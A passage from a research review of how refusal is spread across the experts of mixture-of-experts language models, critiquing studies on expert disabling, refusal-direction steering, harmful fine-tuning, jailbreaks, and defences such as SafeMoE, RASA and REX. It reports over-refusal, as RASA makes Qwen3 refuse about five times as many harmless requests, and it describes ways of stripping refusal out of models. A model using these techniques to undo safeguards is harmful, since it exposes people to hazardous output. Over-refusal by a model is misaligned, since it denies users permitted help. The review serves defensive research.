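| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 20.8 | 52.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 19.6 | 47.0% |

The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *SAFEx* reports a 22% reduction in Qwen3's refusal rate. The table shows that this is a drop of 22 percentage points, or 23.5% in relative terms. The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose more than fourfold, from 6.4% to 28.4%, but the model still refused about seven in ten.

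The twelve experts are only 0.2% of the model's 6,144, but they probably account for more than 0.2% of expert selections, because the method favours heavily used experts. If every token passed through all twelve, they would make up 3.1% of its 384 expert selections, about 16 times their share of the total. The effect on refusal is still large for so few experts, though less surprising than their 0.2% share makes it seem.

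Lai and colleagues also argue that sparse models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than dense ones. Jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate by 48.4 percentage points in the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 in the dense Qwen3-32B. But the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters per token, so the difference may have nothing to do with experts.

### Do the two groups of experts have different jobs?

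The evidence that the experts divide into detection and control groups is weaker than the evidence that the disabled experts matter. The division is based on comparing plain harmful requests with ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are meant to get the model to answer. But the four models still refused about half of the disguised requests, so the comparison is only partly between refusal and compliance. Jailbreaks also change the wording, often drastically, which can change the routing whether or not the model refuses.

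Neither group's definition uses the harmless prompts, so an expert can count as a control expert even if it is just as active on them. Lai and colleagues observe that harmless prompts activate experts in much the same way as plain harmful ones. Some control experts may simply handle plainly worded requests of any kind.

Their counts also include the tokens of the reply, which makes them harder to interpret. Refusals tend to contain the same phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". An expert that specialises in apologetic phrases would be selected more often when the model refused, even if other parts of the model had already determined that it would refuse. Routing alone can't distinguish an expert that leads the model to refuse from one that helps to write the refusal.

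### Missing controls

The fall in refusals would be much stronger evidence if disabling random experts had little effect. The June 2025 preprint of *SAFEx* doesn't report this test. The conference slides by Lai and colleagues mention random experts as a comparison for the probes, but not for the disabling experiment. The preprint's closest substitute is a set of 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, chosen without the method's check that an expert is consistently active across samples of prompts. Disabling these lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points, from 93.6% to 86.6%. So the size of the fall depends on which experts are disabled, but one alternative set isn't enough to establish the effect of disabling a typical set.

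Removing experts can weaken refusal even when they weren't chosen for any link to it. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied a common way of making sparse models faster, using fewer experts per token. They tested nine models on 472 harmful requests, keeping about two thirds of the usual number of active experts. With a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse, Qwen1.5-MoE gave harmful answers to 65.0% of the requests, up 18.4 points from 46.6%. The increase was 9.5 points in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Human annotators put the increase for Qwen1.5-MoE lower, at 13.6 points.

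These figures are not directly comparable with those in *SAFEx*, which come from plain requests, but they show that a fall this large in Qwen1.5-MoE need not mean that anyone has found its refusal experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B became safer with fewer active experts, so general weakening is a less likely explanation for the 22-point fall in Qwen3. However, the interventions differ, since using fewer experts removes the lowest-ranked ones for each token, while *SAFEx* disables the same experts throughout.

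Five of the nine models, including all three affected ones, do not rescale the router weights after selection, so using fewer experts also makes the layer's total expert output smaller. None of the four models that do rescale gave significantly more harmful answers under this jailbreak. Part of the effect may therefore come from weaker expert output in general.

In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo and colleagues also found that using all the usual experts for the prompt and the first generated token left at most 0.9 points of the increase in the affected models. This is evidence that experts contribute to refusal mostly while the model reads the request and begins to reply. A routing count over a whole reply mostly covers later tokens, when the model has usually committed to answering or refusing.

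A better control would disable the same number of experts in the same layers, chosen at random from those with similar levels of use, and repeat this several times. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) used a similar control in a study of hazardous knowledge rather than refusal. It tested five random selections, each time removing as many of the original experts from each layer as the targeted removal did.

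The *SAFEx* preprint also reports no test of general ability with the experts disabled. A badly damaged model may produce nonsense, which lowers the refusal rate because it doesn't count as a refusal. A standard knowledge test would catch severe damage but not every side effect. In the three models that *SafeStart* found less safe, for example, MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points.

Lai and colleagues took the harmful requests from several collections and the harmless ones from two of them, so the groups could also differ in topic, length and style. The matched comparison in *RARE* suggests such differences can have a large effect on routing. This is a problem for choosing the experts and interpreting the probes, but it can't by itself explain why refusals fell when the experts were disabled.

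Training experiments also need a control in which randomly chosen experts are trained. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that safety training on random experts also made models highly resistant to the attack the training targeted, though the models refused more harmless requests and lost more general ability. So if training a chosen set of experts makes a model refuse more, this doesn't show that refusal was already located in those experts.

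### What a single expert's output can reproduce

Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in dense models depends largely on one direction in the hidden state, and that researchers can suppress refusal by steering the model along it. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) used this method to study where refusal sits in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE. They first took a direction from the output of a whole layer, then tested how much of its effect they could reproduce with a direction from the experts' outputs alone.

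Each model was tested without a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message), with a brief instruction to refuse harmful requests, and with longer safety guidelines. GPT-4o then judged whether the replies to 100 harmful requests were harmful answers, refusals or neither.

With whole-layer steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 66% and 94% of the requests. The table shows the average rates for expert-level steering as a share of the whole-layer rates. "Fixed" means the researchers had to use the same location as the whole-layer method, while "free" means they could choose a better one.

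| Source of the steering direction | Free location | Fixed location |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 78% | 54% |
| All experts in one layer | 78% | 61% |

A single expert's output can contain enough information to suppress most refusals, but the best expert is often not in the layer where whole-layer steering works best. A search that isn't limited to that layer also has more candidates to try, so it is unsurprising that it has some advantage.

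The 78% measures how much of the effect one expert can reproduce, not how much of refusal is located there. These percentages don't add up like shares of a whole. Several experts might each reproduce 78% of the effect if their outputs contain similar information, and with the brief safety instruction, one expert in gpt-oss-20b reached 112%. When Marbut and colleagues combined directions from two experts in that model, harmful answers fell to 5% or less, though this may only mean that the combination was too crude.

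The experiment also tests something different from the one in *SAFEx*. Disabling an expert tests whether the model needs it to refuse, while steering with an expert's output tests whether that output contains a direction that can suppress refusal. An expert's output might contain such a direction even if the model still refuses normally without that expert.

### Correcting for what the models do anyway

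The percentages include harmful answers that the models would give even without steering. With no system prompt, OLMoE gives harmful answers to 64% of the requests without steering and to 90% with whole-layer steering, so an intervention that did nothing would score 64/90, or 71%. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and system prompt, it would score 27%.

Subtracting the unsteered rate from both numbers gives a fairer measure. For example, if steering with an expert raised OLMoE's rate from 64% to 77%, that would be 13 of the possible 26 points, or half the effect. Calculated this way from the paper's results, the averages for one expert are about 73% with a free location and 45% with a fixed one, both lower than the reported figures.

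The averages also hide large differences between models. Steering one expert at a fixed location reached an average of 97% of the whole-layer rate in OLMoE, 46% in gpt-oss-20b and 20% in Mixtral, which is no better than leaving Mixtral unsteered. OLMoE's high unsteered rate suggests that its safety training is rather weak, so its refusals may be easy to suppress by steering almost anywhere in the model.

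Fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful answers. The next table combines the three system prompts.

| Model | Steering | Harmful answer | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Whole layer | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-20b | One expert, free | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-20b | One expert, fixed | 38% | 3% | 59% |
| Mixtral | Whole layer | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Mixtral | One expert, free | 60% | 4% | 36% |
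| Mixtral | One expert, fixed | 18% | 48% | 35% |
| OLMoE | Whole layer | 92% | 2% | 5% |
| OLMoE | One expert, free | 85% | 10% | 6% |
| OLMoE | One expert, fixed | 90% | 7% | 3% |

The "neither" column covers incoherent text, evasions and stray reasoning, none of which appeared without steering. In gpt-oss-20b, steering with one expert at the fixed location left only 3% refusals, but most of the other replies were not real answers. In Mixtral, the same steering lowered refusals from 80% to 48% without any increase in harmful answers. Refusal rates alone would greatly overstate how effective both interventions were. *SAFEx* reports refusal rates, so useless replies could account for an unknown part of its 22-point fall.

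The judge was reasonably reliable, agreeing with human raters on whether a reply was a harmful answer in 84.5% of cases. With only 100 requests per setting, though, a measured rate near 50% could easily be off by five points or more. The results also depended heavily on steering strength, so some of the gap between expert and whole-layer steering may exist only because the researchers didn't find the best strength. They also made gpt-oss-20b reply without its usual written reasoning, so the results may not apply when the model reasons before refusing.

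### Routing counts are a poor guide

Marbut and colleagues also compared how often the router ranked each expert first on harmful and harmless prompts. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, the difference was small for most experts and large for a few. Taken alone, this looks like evidence for a few dominant safety experts.

The router weights in gpt-oss-20b weaken that picture. The top four of a layer's 32 experts hold 15% of the router's probability on average, close to the minimum of 12.5% that they would hold under an even split. The top expert's weight is only about 1.1 times that of the fourth.

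Probabilities of 3.9%, 3.8%, 3.7% and 3.6% would fit both figures. Rescaled to sum to one, they give the four experts weights of about 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. If an expert always ranked first on harmful prompts and second on harmless ones, a count of top choices would show its use falling from 100% to zero, although its weight would change by only about 0.01. When the researchers counted all the active experts instead of only the top one, the differences between harmful and harmless prompts were spread over more experts, and the entropy, which measures this spread, rose by 38%.

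However, experts with similar weights can still have different effects, because their outputs can differ in size and direction. So the 15% figure undermines the use of top-expert counts as evidence that one expert dominates, but it doesn't show that all four active experts matter equally for refusal.

A more direct test is whether experts with large routing differences are better for steering than random ones. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers for each group, with the experts identified by routing first. The researchers had already screened both groups for signs that the experts could suppress refusal.

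| Model | No system prompt | Brief instruction | Longer guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32% / 12% | 20% / 10% | 19% / 13% |
| Mixtral | 25% / 23% | 4% / 21% | 6% / 13% |
| OLMoE | 27% / 28% | 33% / 27% | 41% / 41% |

The experts identified by routing did significantly better than the random experts only in gpt-oss-20b. In Mixtral with the brief instruction, the random experts did much better, at 21% compared with 4%. The statistical test could detect only an advantage for the routing-identified experts, so this opposite result could not count as significant.

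Over all experts, the routing difference correlated only weakly with the effect of steering on refusal, with correlations from −0.35 to 0.32 across models and system prompts. Marbut and colleagues also looked for the expert whose direction was most similar to the whole layer's. This expert was among the ten with the largest routing differences in only one of the nine combinations. It ranked in the top half of the model's experts in eight of them, so routing counts may carry some information, but far too little for a reliable shortlist.

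Marbut and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because their counts, taken while the models read the prompts, identify experts that detect harm, while steering works best with experts that control the response. This is plausible, but the experts with large routing differences may instead have been responding to the harmful prompts' topics. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts on the same topics would distinguish these explanations.

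### Refusal outside the experts

Safety instructions in the system prompt made steering through the experts less effective. For the fixed-location methods, the paper reports an average of 76% of the whole-layer rate without a system prompt and 46% with one (its detailed results imply about 49%). Part of this fall is an artefact, because safety instructions also reduce harmful answers when the models aren't steered. Subtracting the unsteered rates gives averages of about 55% without a system prompt and 42% with one. The fall occurs in gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral but not in OLMoE.

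Marbut and colleagues propose that refusal has two sources. The experts would produce refusals learned in training, while attention would bring in instructions from the system prompt. This fits attention's role in moving information between tokens. Nobody has tested the proposal directly here, since that would require steering with attention's output alone.

The gap between expert and whole-layer steering also suggests that part of refusal bypasses a layer's experts. The expert methods use only what that layer's experts add to the hidden state, while the whole-layer method uses the full hidden state after the layer, which also includes the output of attention and of experts in previous layers. The part of refusal that bypasses one layer's experts may therefore come from attention, from earlier experts or from both.

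*SAFEx* and the steering study both suggest that refusal is unevenly distributed. Disabling a few experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B had a much larger effect than their number would suggest, and in the steering study some experts' outputs worked far better than others. But neither study found a small set of experts that accounts for all refusal. Qwen3 still refused 71.6% of harmful requests without its 12 control experts, and the system-prompt results suggest that attention also plays a part. Researchers could better separate the roles of attention and the thousands of other experts by disabling both kinds of component in the same model and measuring harmful answers as well as refusals.

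## The risk to safety training and how training can reduce it

If a sparse model's refusals depended on a handful of experts, its safety training could be easy to undo. The argument has three premises:

1. Refusal leans on few experts.
2. Someone can alter those experts, or the routing to them, without ruining the rest of the model.
3. Someone who wants to do so has the necessary access.

Researchers have weakened refusal in open-weight models by intervening on experts. How worrying this is depends on how far each premise holds and whether dense models are any less vulnerable.

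### Testing the first two premises

The first premise holds only in a weak form. In *SAFEx*, Qwen3-30B-A3B still refused most harmful requests with 12 of its experts disabled, and Marbut and colleagues found that routing counts are a poor guide to which experts matter for steering refusal. The evidence in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* is also mixed. The paper scores each of Mixtral's 256 experts by how often the router selects it and by how strongly its router weights affect the model's loss. Selections were spread over much of the model and differed only modestly between harmless and harmful prompts, while influence on the loss was much more concentrated. However, the loss depends on everything the model predicts, so an expert that strongly affects it may have nothing to do with refusal.

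The second premise requires evidence that the model still works after the change, which *SAFEx* lacks. The most useful evidence comes from an intervention meant to improve models. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) made models favour some experts and avoid others while running, without retraining. One aim was faithfulness, meaning here that the model answers from a supplied document even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. The table gives the percentage of faithful answers before and after steering. The last row is a control, an ordinary reading test.

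| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contradict each other | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| Document without the answer | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| Altered facts (FaithEval) | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| Altered facts (CF-TriviaQA) | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| Altered facts (MQuAKE) | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
| Ordinary reading test | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

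Faithfulness mostly rose, and scores on the control, a fairly easy reading test, hardly changed. So changing which experts a model uses can change its behaviour without obvious damage, though one such test can't rule out damage elsewhere.

Fayyaz and colleagues also steered models towards safety. They report that the share of safe replies to harmful requests rose by up to 20% (apparently percentage points), with no increase in refusals of harmless ones. Jiacheng Liang and three colleagues at Stony Brook University found smaller gains when they tested the method against three kinds of jailbreak in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. The share of harmless replies rose by only two to four points in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

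### Who has the access

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change them, so the third premise holds for open-weight models. But they don't need to know anything about experts to remove most refusals from a sparse model, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples does this, as the experiments below show. The additional risk from concentrated refusal is therefore whatever an attack on experts achieves beyond fine-tuning, which may be little. Such an attack could matter more to someone who can run a large model but lacks the hardware to train one. Published descriptions of experts might help that person, as Herbst and colleagues warned, although their labels are sometimes wrong.

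Customers of a fine-tuning service have less access. They upload training examples, and the provider trains the model and keeps the weights. Customers can't select an expert or edit the router, but training on their examples can still change the model's routing. *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) addresses this situation and cites services from OpenAI and Google. Because the provider controls the training procedure, it can build a defence into it.

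Someone who uses a hosted model through a chat window can only write prompts. The wording affects the hidden states and therefore the routing, so a jailbreak may well lead the model to use different experts, but the user cannot observe or directly control this. The third premise mostly fails for these users. The practical question is whether the model withstands jailbreaks, which matters just as much for dense models.

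A well-meaning customer can also weaken a model's refusal without noticing, by fine-tuning it on ordinary data. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three sparse models on 5,500 ordinary instruction-following examples and found that the models then gave more harmful replies.

### Dense models have a similar weakness

Refusal can have a very narrow basis even in a model with no experts, so none of this shows that sparsity is to blame. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each depended largely on one direction in the hidden state. One direction is about 0.02% of the dimensions in a hidden state with 4,096 entries, while 12 of 6,144 experts is about 0.2%, though the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

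*MASCing* (2026) cites similar findings from other studies of dense models, which traced safety to particular layers, to small sets of neurons and even to a single attention head whose removal significantly weakened safety.

Marbut and colleagues suppressed most refusals in all three sparse models they tested by steering a whole layer, so sparse models share the weakness that Arditi and colleagues found. Someone with the weights therefore already has at least one effective way to weaken refusal, and targeting experts adds another. It is unclear whether this addition makes the model less safe in practice.

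To find out, researchers would need to train a dense and a sparse model on the same data, give both the same safety training, and compare how many harmful answers an attacker could get for the same effort and loss of general ability. The comparison in *SAFEx* falls well short of this because it didn't match the models' computation per token. Kim and colleagues say that defences designed for dense models work less well in sparse ones, but all eight of their models are sparse, so their results can't show how much better the same defences would work in a comparable dense model.

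### SafeMoE: keeping the old routing for harmful requests

Kim and colleagues' defence, SafeMoE, starts from an observation about fine-tuning. As training went on, the router's probabilities for harmful requests moved away from those of the original safety-trained model, and the share of harmful replies rose with the distance. They call this safety routing drift and measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. SafeMoE adds a penalty on the drift:

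L = average over harmful requests and layers of D(p_original ‖ p_fine-tuned)

Here p is the router's probability distribution over all experts at the last token of the request. SafeMoE divides the router scores by a temperature τ before applying the softmax. A low τ concentrates the penalty on the top-ranked experts.

In the earlier worked example, four experts had the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and so the probabilities 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If fine-tuning swaps the scores of the top two experts, the divergence is 0.41, compared with 0.055 if it swaps those of the bottom two. With τ = 0.5, the original probabilities become 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002. The divergence then rises to 1.50 for swapping the top two and falls to 0.027 for swapping the bottom two.

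The procedure needs little data and adds little training time. Before fine-tuning, the provider records the original model's routing on 100 harmful requests. The provider then fine-tunes as usual, but pauses once per pass through the data to reduce the penalty on those requests. The provider doesn't need to write any refusals. For OLMoE, the procedure added 17 seconds to an 809-second run, or 2.1%.

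In the main test, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 5,000 examples of an ordinary task, either summarising dialogues or writing SQL queries, mixed with 500 harmful examples. They compared SafeMoE with four existing defences. SafeInstr adds safe examples to the training data, SaLoRA changes the starting point of training, and Antidote and SafeDelta edit the parameters afterwards. The table gives the percentage of replies to harmful requests that an automated classifier judged unsafe.

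| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Best other defence | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0 | 62 | 13 (SafeDelta) | 5 |
| OLMoE, SQL | 0 | 64 | 33 (SafeDelta) | 17 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3 | 49 | 11 (SafeInstr) | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, SQL | 3 | 37 | 8 (SafeInstr) | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 0 | 70 | 25 (SafeInstr) | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SQL | 0 | 72 | 21 (SafeInstr) | 4 |

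SafeMoE did best in every row, and performance on the fine-tuning task was at most one point lower than without a defence. The 5% in the abstract is the result for OLMoE on summaries. The 17% on SQL is less impressive, though still about half the figure for the next best defence.

Five larger models went through a harsher test, using only 500 harmful examples. The share of unsafe replies rose to between 67% and 84% without a defence, but stayed between 2% and 8% with SafeMoE. For gpt-oss-20b, it rose from 2% to 84% without SafeMoE and to 7% with it. The model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell from 85.4 to 77.5 without SafeMoE and to 79.6 with it, so SafeMoE prevented only part of the drop. The paper gives no results for the other defences on these models.

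### Is routing drift the cause?

Kim and colleagues conclude that drift undermines safety because harmful requests no longer reach the right experts, but their set-up suggests a different possibility. Most of the experiments fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small additional matrices. The paper's list of settings shows that these matrices were attached only to the attention step, so neither the routers nor the experts changed in those runs. The routing drifted because attention was producing different hidden states.

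Those altered hidden states could weaken refusal directly, and routing drift could be a side effect. In that case, SafeMoE's penalty can only work by changing attention again so that the hidden states of harmful requests produce router scores similar to the original ones. This preserves the part of the hidden state that determines the router scores, and perhaps much of the information about harm. A penalty on changes in the hidden state might do the same in a dense model, which has no experts.

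The correlation between routing drift and harmful replies doesn't show that drift causes them, because both grow during training, as would almost any other measure of how much the model has changed. Kim and colleagues also fully fine-tuned OLMoE, so that the experts could change too. In that setting, SafeMoE reduced unsafe replies from 58% to 2%. They take this as confirmation that routing is central, but it is equally consistent with the hidden-state explanation. A better test would be to force a model damaged by harmful fine-tuning to use its original routing, and check whether the refusals return.

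This may not matter much to a provider, since the defence works either way. But it matters for the fragility argument, because the experiment doesn't show that refusal fails when particular experts drop out.

SafeMoE protects a model only while the provider controls the training, because someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights can leave the penalty out. Kim and colleagues didn't test it against a customer who knows about the defence. They varied the proportion of harmful examples, but not the kind. The penalty covers only the routing at the last token of each request, so an informed attacker would look for training data that changes the replies while leaving that routing alone. They also didn't measure how often the protected models refuse harmless requests.

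### RASA: repairing the experts that jailbreaks reach

Liang and colleagues developed RASA, a method that makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks before its release. They suspect that ordinary safety training of sparse models can change the router to send dangerous prompts to experts that already behave safely, instead of making every expert safe. The other experts remain unsafe, and a new jailbreak may reach them.

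RASA works with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. One is a plain version that the model refuses, and the other is a jailbreak version that it answers. For each expert, it calculates

Δ = share of jailbreak prompts' tokens that use the expert − share of plain prompts' tokens that use it

If an expert processes 30% of the tokens in successful jailbreaks and 12% of those in the plain versions, Δ is 0.18. In RASA, the "safety-critical" experts are those with the highest Δ, meaning they are unusually active when safety fails. Kim and colleagues use the same phrase for nearly the opposite, the experts that a well-behaved model uses most on harmful requests.

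Training then alternates between two phases. The first freezes the router and trains only the selected experts to refuse the jailbreak prompts, using varied refusals so that they don't memorise one phrase. The second freezes the experts and trains the router, at each layer, to treat jailbreak prompts more like the plain versions. Three rounds were enough. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, finding the experts took about an hour and a half on one H100 chip, and each round of training took nine minutes on four H100s.

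The next table shows the percentage of replies that a language model judged harmless under three jailbreaks. These alter characters in the text of the request, hide the request in nested stories, or rewrite it persuasively. The last column shows the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the tested model refused. For these results, RASA was trained on all three jailbreaks.

| Model | Defence | Altered characters | Nested stories | Persuasion | Harmless requests refused |
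|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | None | 47 | 10 | 24 | 17 |
| OLMoE | SafeMoE | 53 | 18 | 30 | 22 |
| OLMoE | RASA | 100 | 100 | 98 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | SafeMoE | 12 | 8 | 13 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RASA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24 |

SafeMoE does badly in this comparison, but it was designed to preserve a model's existing safety during fine-tuning, not to add resistance to jailbreaks that already work on the model. RASA's scores are excellent, and its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly. But with RASA, Qwen3 refused almost five times as many harmless requests as before (last column). The paper calls this increase modest, which is hard to justify. Ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters was much worse, making the models refuse between half and all of these harmless requests, depending on the model and the jailbreak.

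### Does RASA repair the right experts?

The best evidence for the shortcut comes from an experiment on OLMoE. Liang and colleagues trained one version in the ordinary way and another with RASA, then made both use the original model's routing on the jailbreak prompts.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
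| Altered characters | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Nested stories | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Restoring the old routing left only 27% to 49% of the safety improvement from ordinary training, compared with 89% to 96% of the improvement from RASA. This suggests that much of the safety gained in ordinary training depends on the new routing. But ordinary training had changed the routing five to nine times as much as RASA had, so restoring it was a much larger disruption. Experts that have learned to work with one routing may do everything worse with another. Testing general ability under the old routing would show whether safety suffers more than other abilities.

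The claim that RASA finds the particular experts responsible is less convincing. When Liang and colleagues reset the selected experts to their original parameters, harmless replies fell from 100% to 31%. When they reset the same number of random experts, the figure was 92%. But RASA trains only the selected experts, so most random experts would have had nothing to reset. The test therefore shows only that, as expected, the training took effect in the experts that were trained. In a more informative test, copying the repaired experts into the original model without changing the router raised harmless replies from 10% to 74%, so the new expert parameters account for most of the improvement.

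The repair is also less selective than the paper's figure of 10% to 15% of experts per layer suggests. In OLMoE, RASA picks 128 experts afresh for each batch, and over the whole of training it picked between 234 and 265 different ones, depending on the jailbreak. Between 86% and 96% of them were in the first four layers, which contain only 256 experts, so RASA retrained most of the experts in those layers. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest drift in the upper layers, and their penalty worked much better there than in the lower ones. These findings don't contradict each other, because the studies define the experts they are looking for very differently, but they don't support the idea that every method would find the same small group of safety experts.

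### Unfamiliar and informed attackers

Training on one jailbreak protected the models against that jailbreak but not reliably against others. Liang and colleagues trained two models separately on each of three jailbreaks and tested them on the other two, which gave 12 results. The model became less safe than before training in six of these and improved substantially in only two. Qwen3 trained on persuasion, for example, gave harmless replies to 0% of the altered-character prompts and 6% of the nested stories. These results don't support the paper's claim of consistent improvements on unseen jailbreaks.

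The near-perfect scores come from models that had seen all three methods in training, although the harmful requests were new. On a separate collection of harmful requests, OLMoE still scored between 87% and 99% with the same three methods. Conversations in which an automated attacker adapts over several turns were much harder. RASA produced harmless replies in 20% of them, and a version designed for conversations did so in 45% to 55%.

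Unlike SafeMoE, RASA was tested against an attacker who knew the defence. The attacker had OLMoE's weights, knew which experts RASA had repaired, and searched for prompts that would get a harmful answer while avoiding those experts. The attack succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, 60% after ordinary training and 12% after RASA.

That is encouraging, but the result comes from one attack on one small model. The attack was also limited to prompts that avoid the repaired experts. An attacker without that limit would use other prompts if they worked better, so the 12% may understate the risk. Liang and colleagues also explicitly exclude attackers who alter the model itself, and the RASA results give no reason to expect that refusals would survive harmful fine-tuning of downloaded weights.

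### Redundancy and specialisation

Fayyaz and colleagues argue that safety training should cover all the routes through a model, not just a few experts. This conflicts with an aim of sparse design. Developers don't want to pay to store experts that learn the same things, and some add shared experts partly to prevent this duplication. Fayyaz and colleagues note that in OLMoE, different experts are rarely active together on the same token, which suggests that the model has little redundancy and uses its parameters efficiently. But some duplication could be valuable for refusal, because losing one expert would then matter less.

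Potraghloo and colleagues found three models less safe when fewer experts were active per token. In these models, losing the lower-ranked experts seems to have weakened refusal more than general knowledge, though harmful answers and test accuracy are not measured on a common scale. This hints that lower-ranked experts can be redundant for general knowledge but still needed for refusal.

The conflict may be milder than it appears, because a developer could duplicate refusal across experts without duplicating their other knowledge. Suppose an expert needed ten neurons to contribute to a refusal. OLMoE has about a thousand neurons per expert, so giving all 1,024 experts their own ten would use about 1% of their neurons. The figure of ten is invented, and recognising a disguised harmful request surely takes more, but refusal still takes much less space to store than the contents of a chemistry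 textbook.

Duplicating refusal across experts protects against changes in routing, but the work on dense models implies that it doesn't protect against steering if those experts all push the hidden state in the same direction. A model with a thousand such experts could lose many of them and still refuse, but suppressing that direction would cancel all their contributions at once. Resisting steering would require refusals that don't all depend on the same direction, and neither SafeMoE nor RASA trains for that.

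### Concentrating what one wants to remove

Concentrating refusal in a few experts is a weakness because the model still has the hazardous knowledge when refusal fails. It could be useful, however, to concentrate the knowledge itself. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes a method called REX that adds new experts to a trained model, moves hazardous knowledge into them, and deletes those experts before release.

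The new experts start as copies of the experts that the model uses more on hazardous text than on general text. During training, hazardous text updates only the new experts. General text updates only the original experts and can't use the new ones, so the original experts learn to process it without them and gradually lose their hazardous knowledge because they are no longer trained on it. Additional penalties train the router to send the two kinds of text to different experts. The developers then delete the new experts and apply a light round of unlearning, which is further training meant to erase any hazardous knowledge that remains. They can also keep a version with the new experts for authorised researchers.

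In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the experts lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, by 48.4 points, while accuracy on MMLU changed by less than three points. More importantly, the REX model recovered less of its WMDP-Bio accuracy after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning than a model treated with the best competing unlearning method. The REX model rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the other model rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

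This addresses the case that SafeMoE and RASA leave open, in which someone has the weights and trains the model further, but only for knowledge that a developer can identify and collect in advance. Much of what a model should refuse, such as writing a threatening letter, draws on abilities that it needs for ordinary work, so a developer could not delete them. Someone who already has hazardous texts could also restore the knowledge by training the released model on them.
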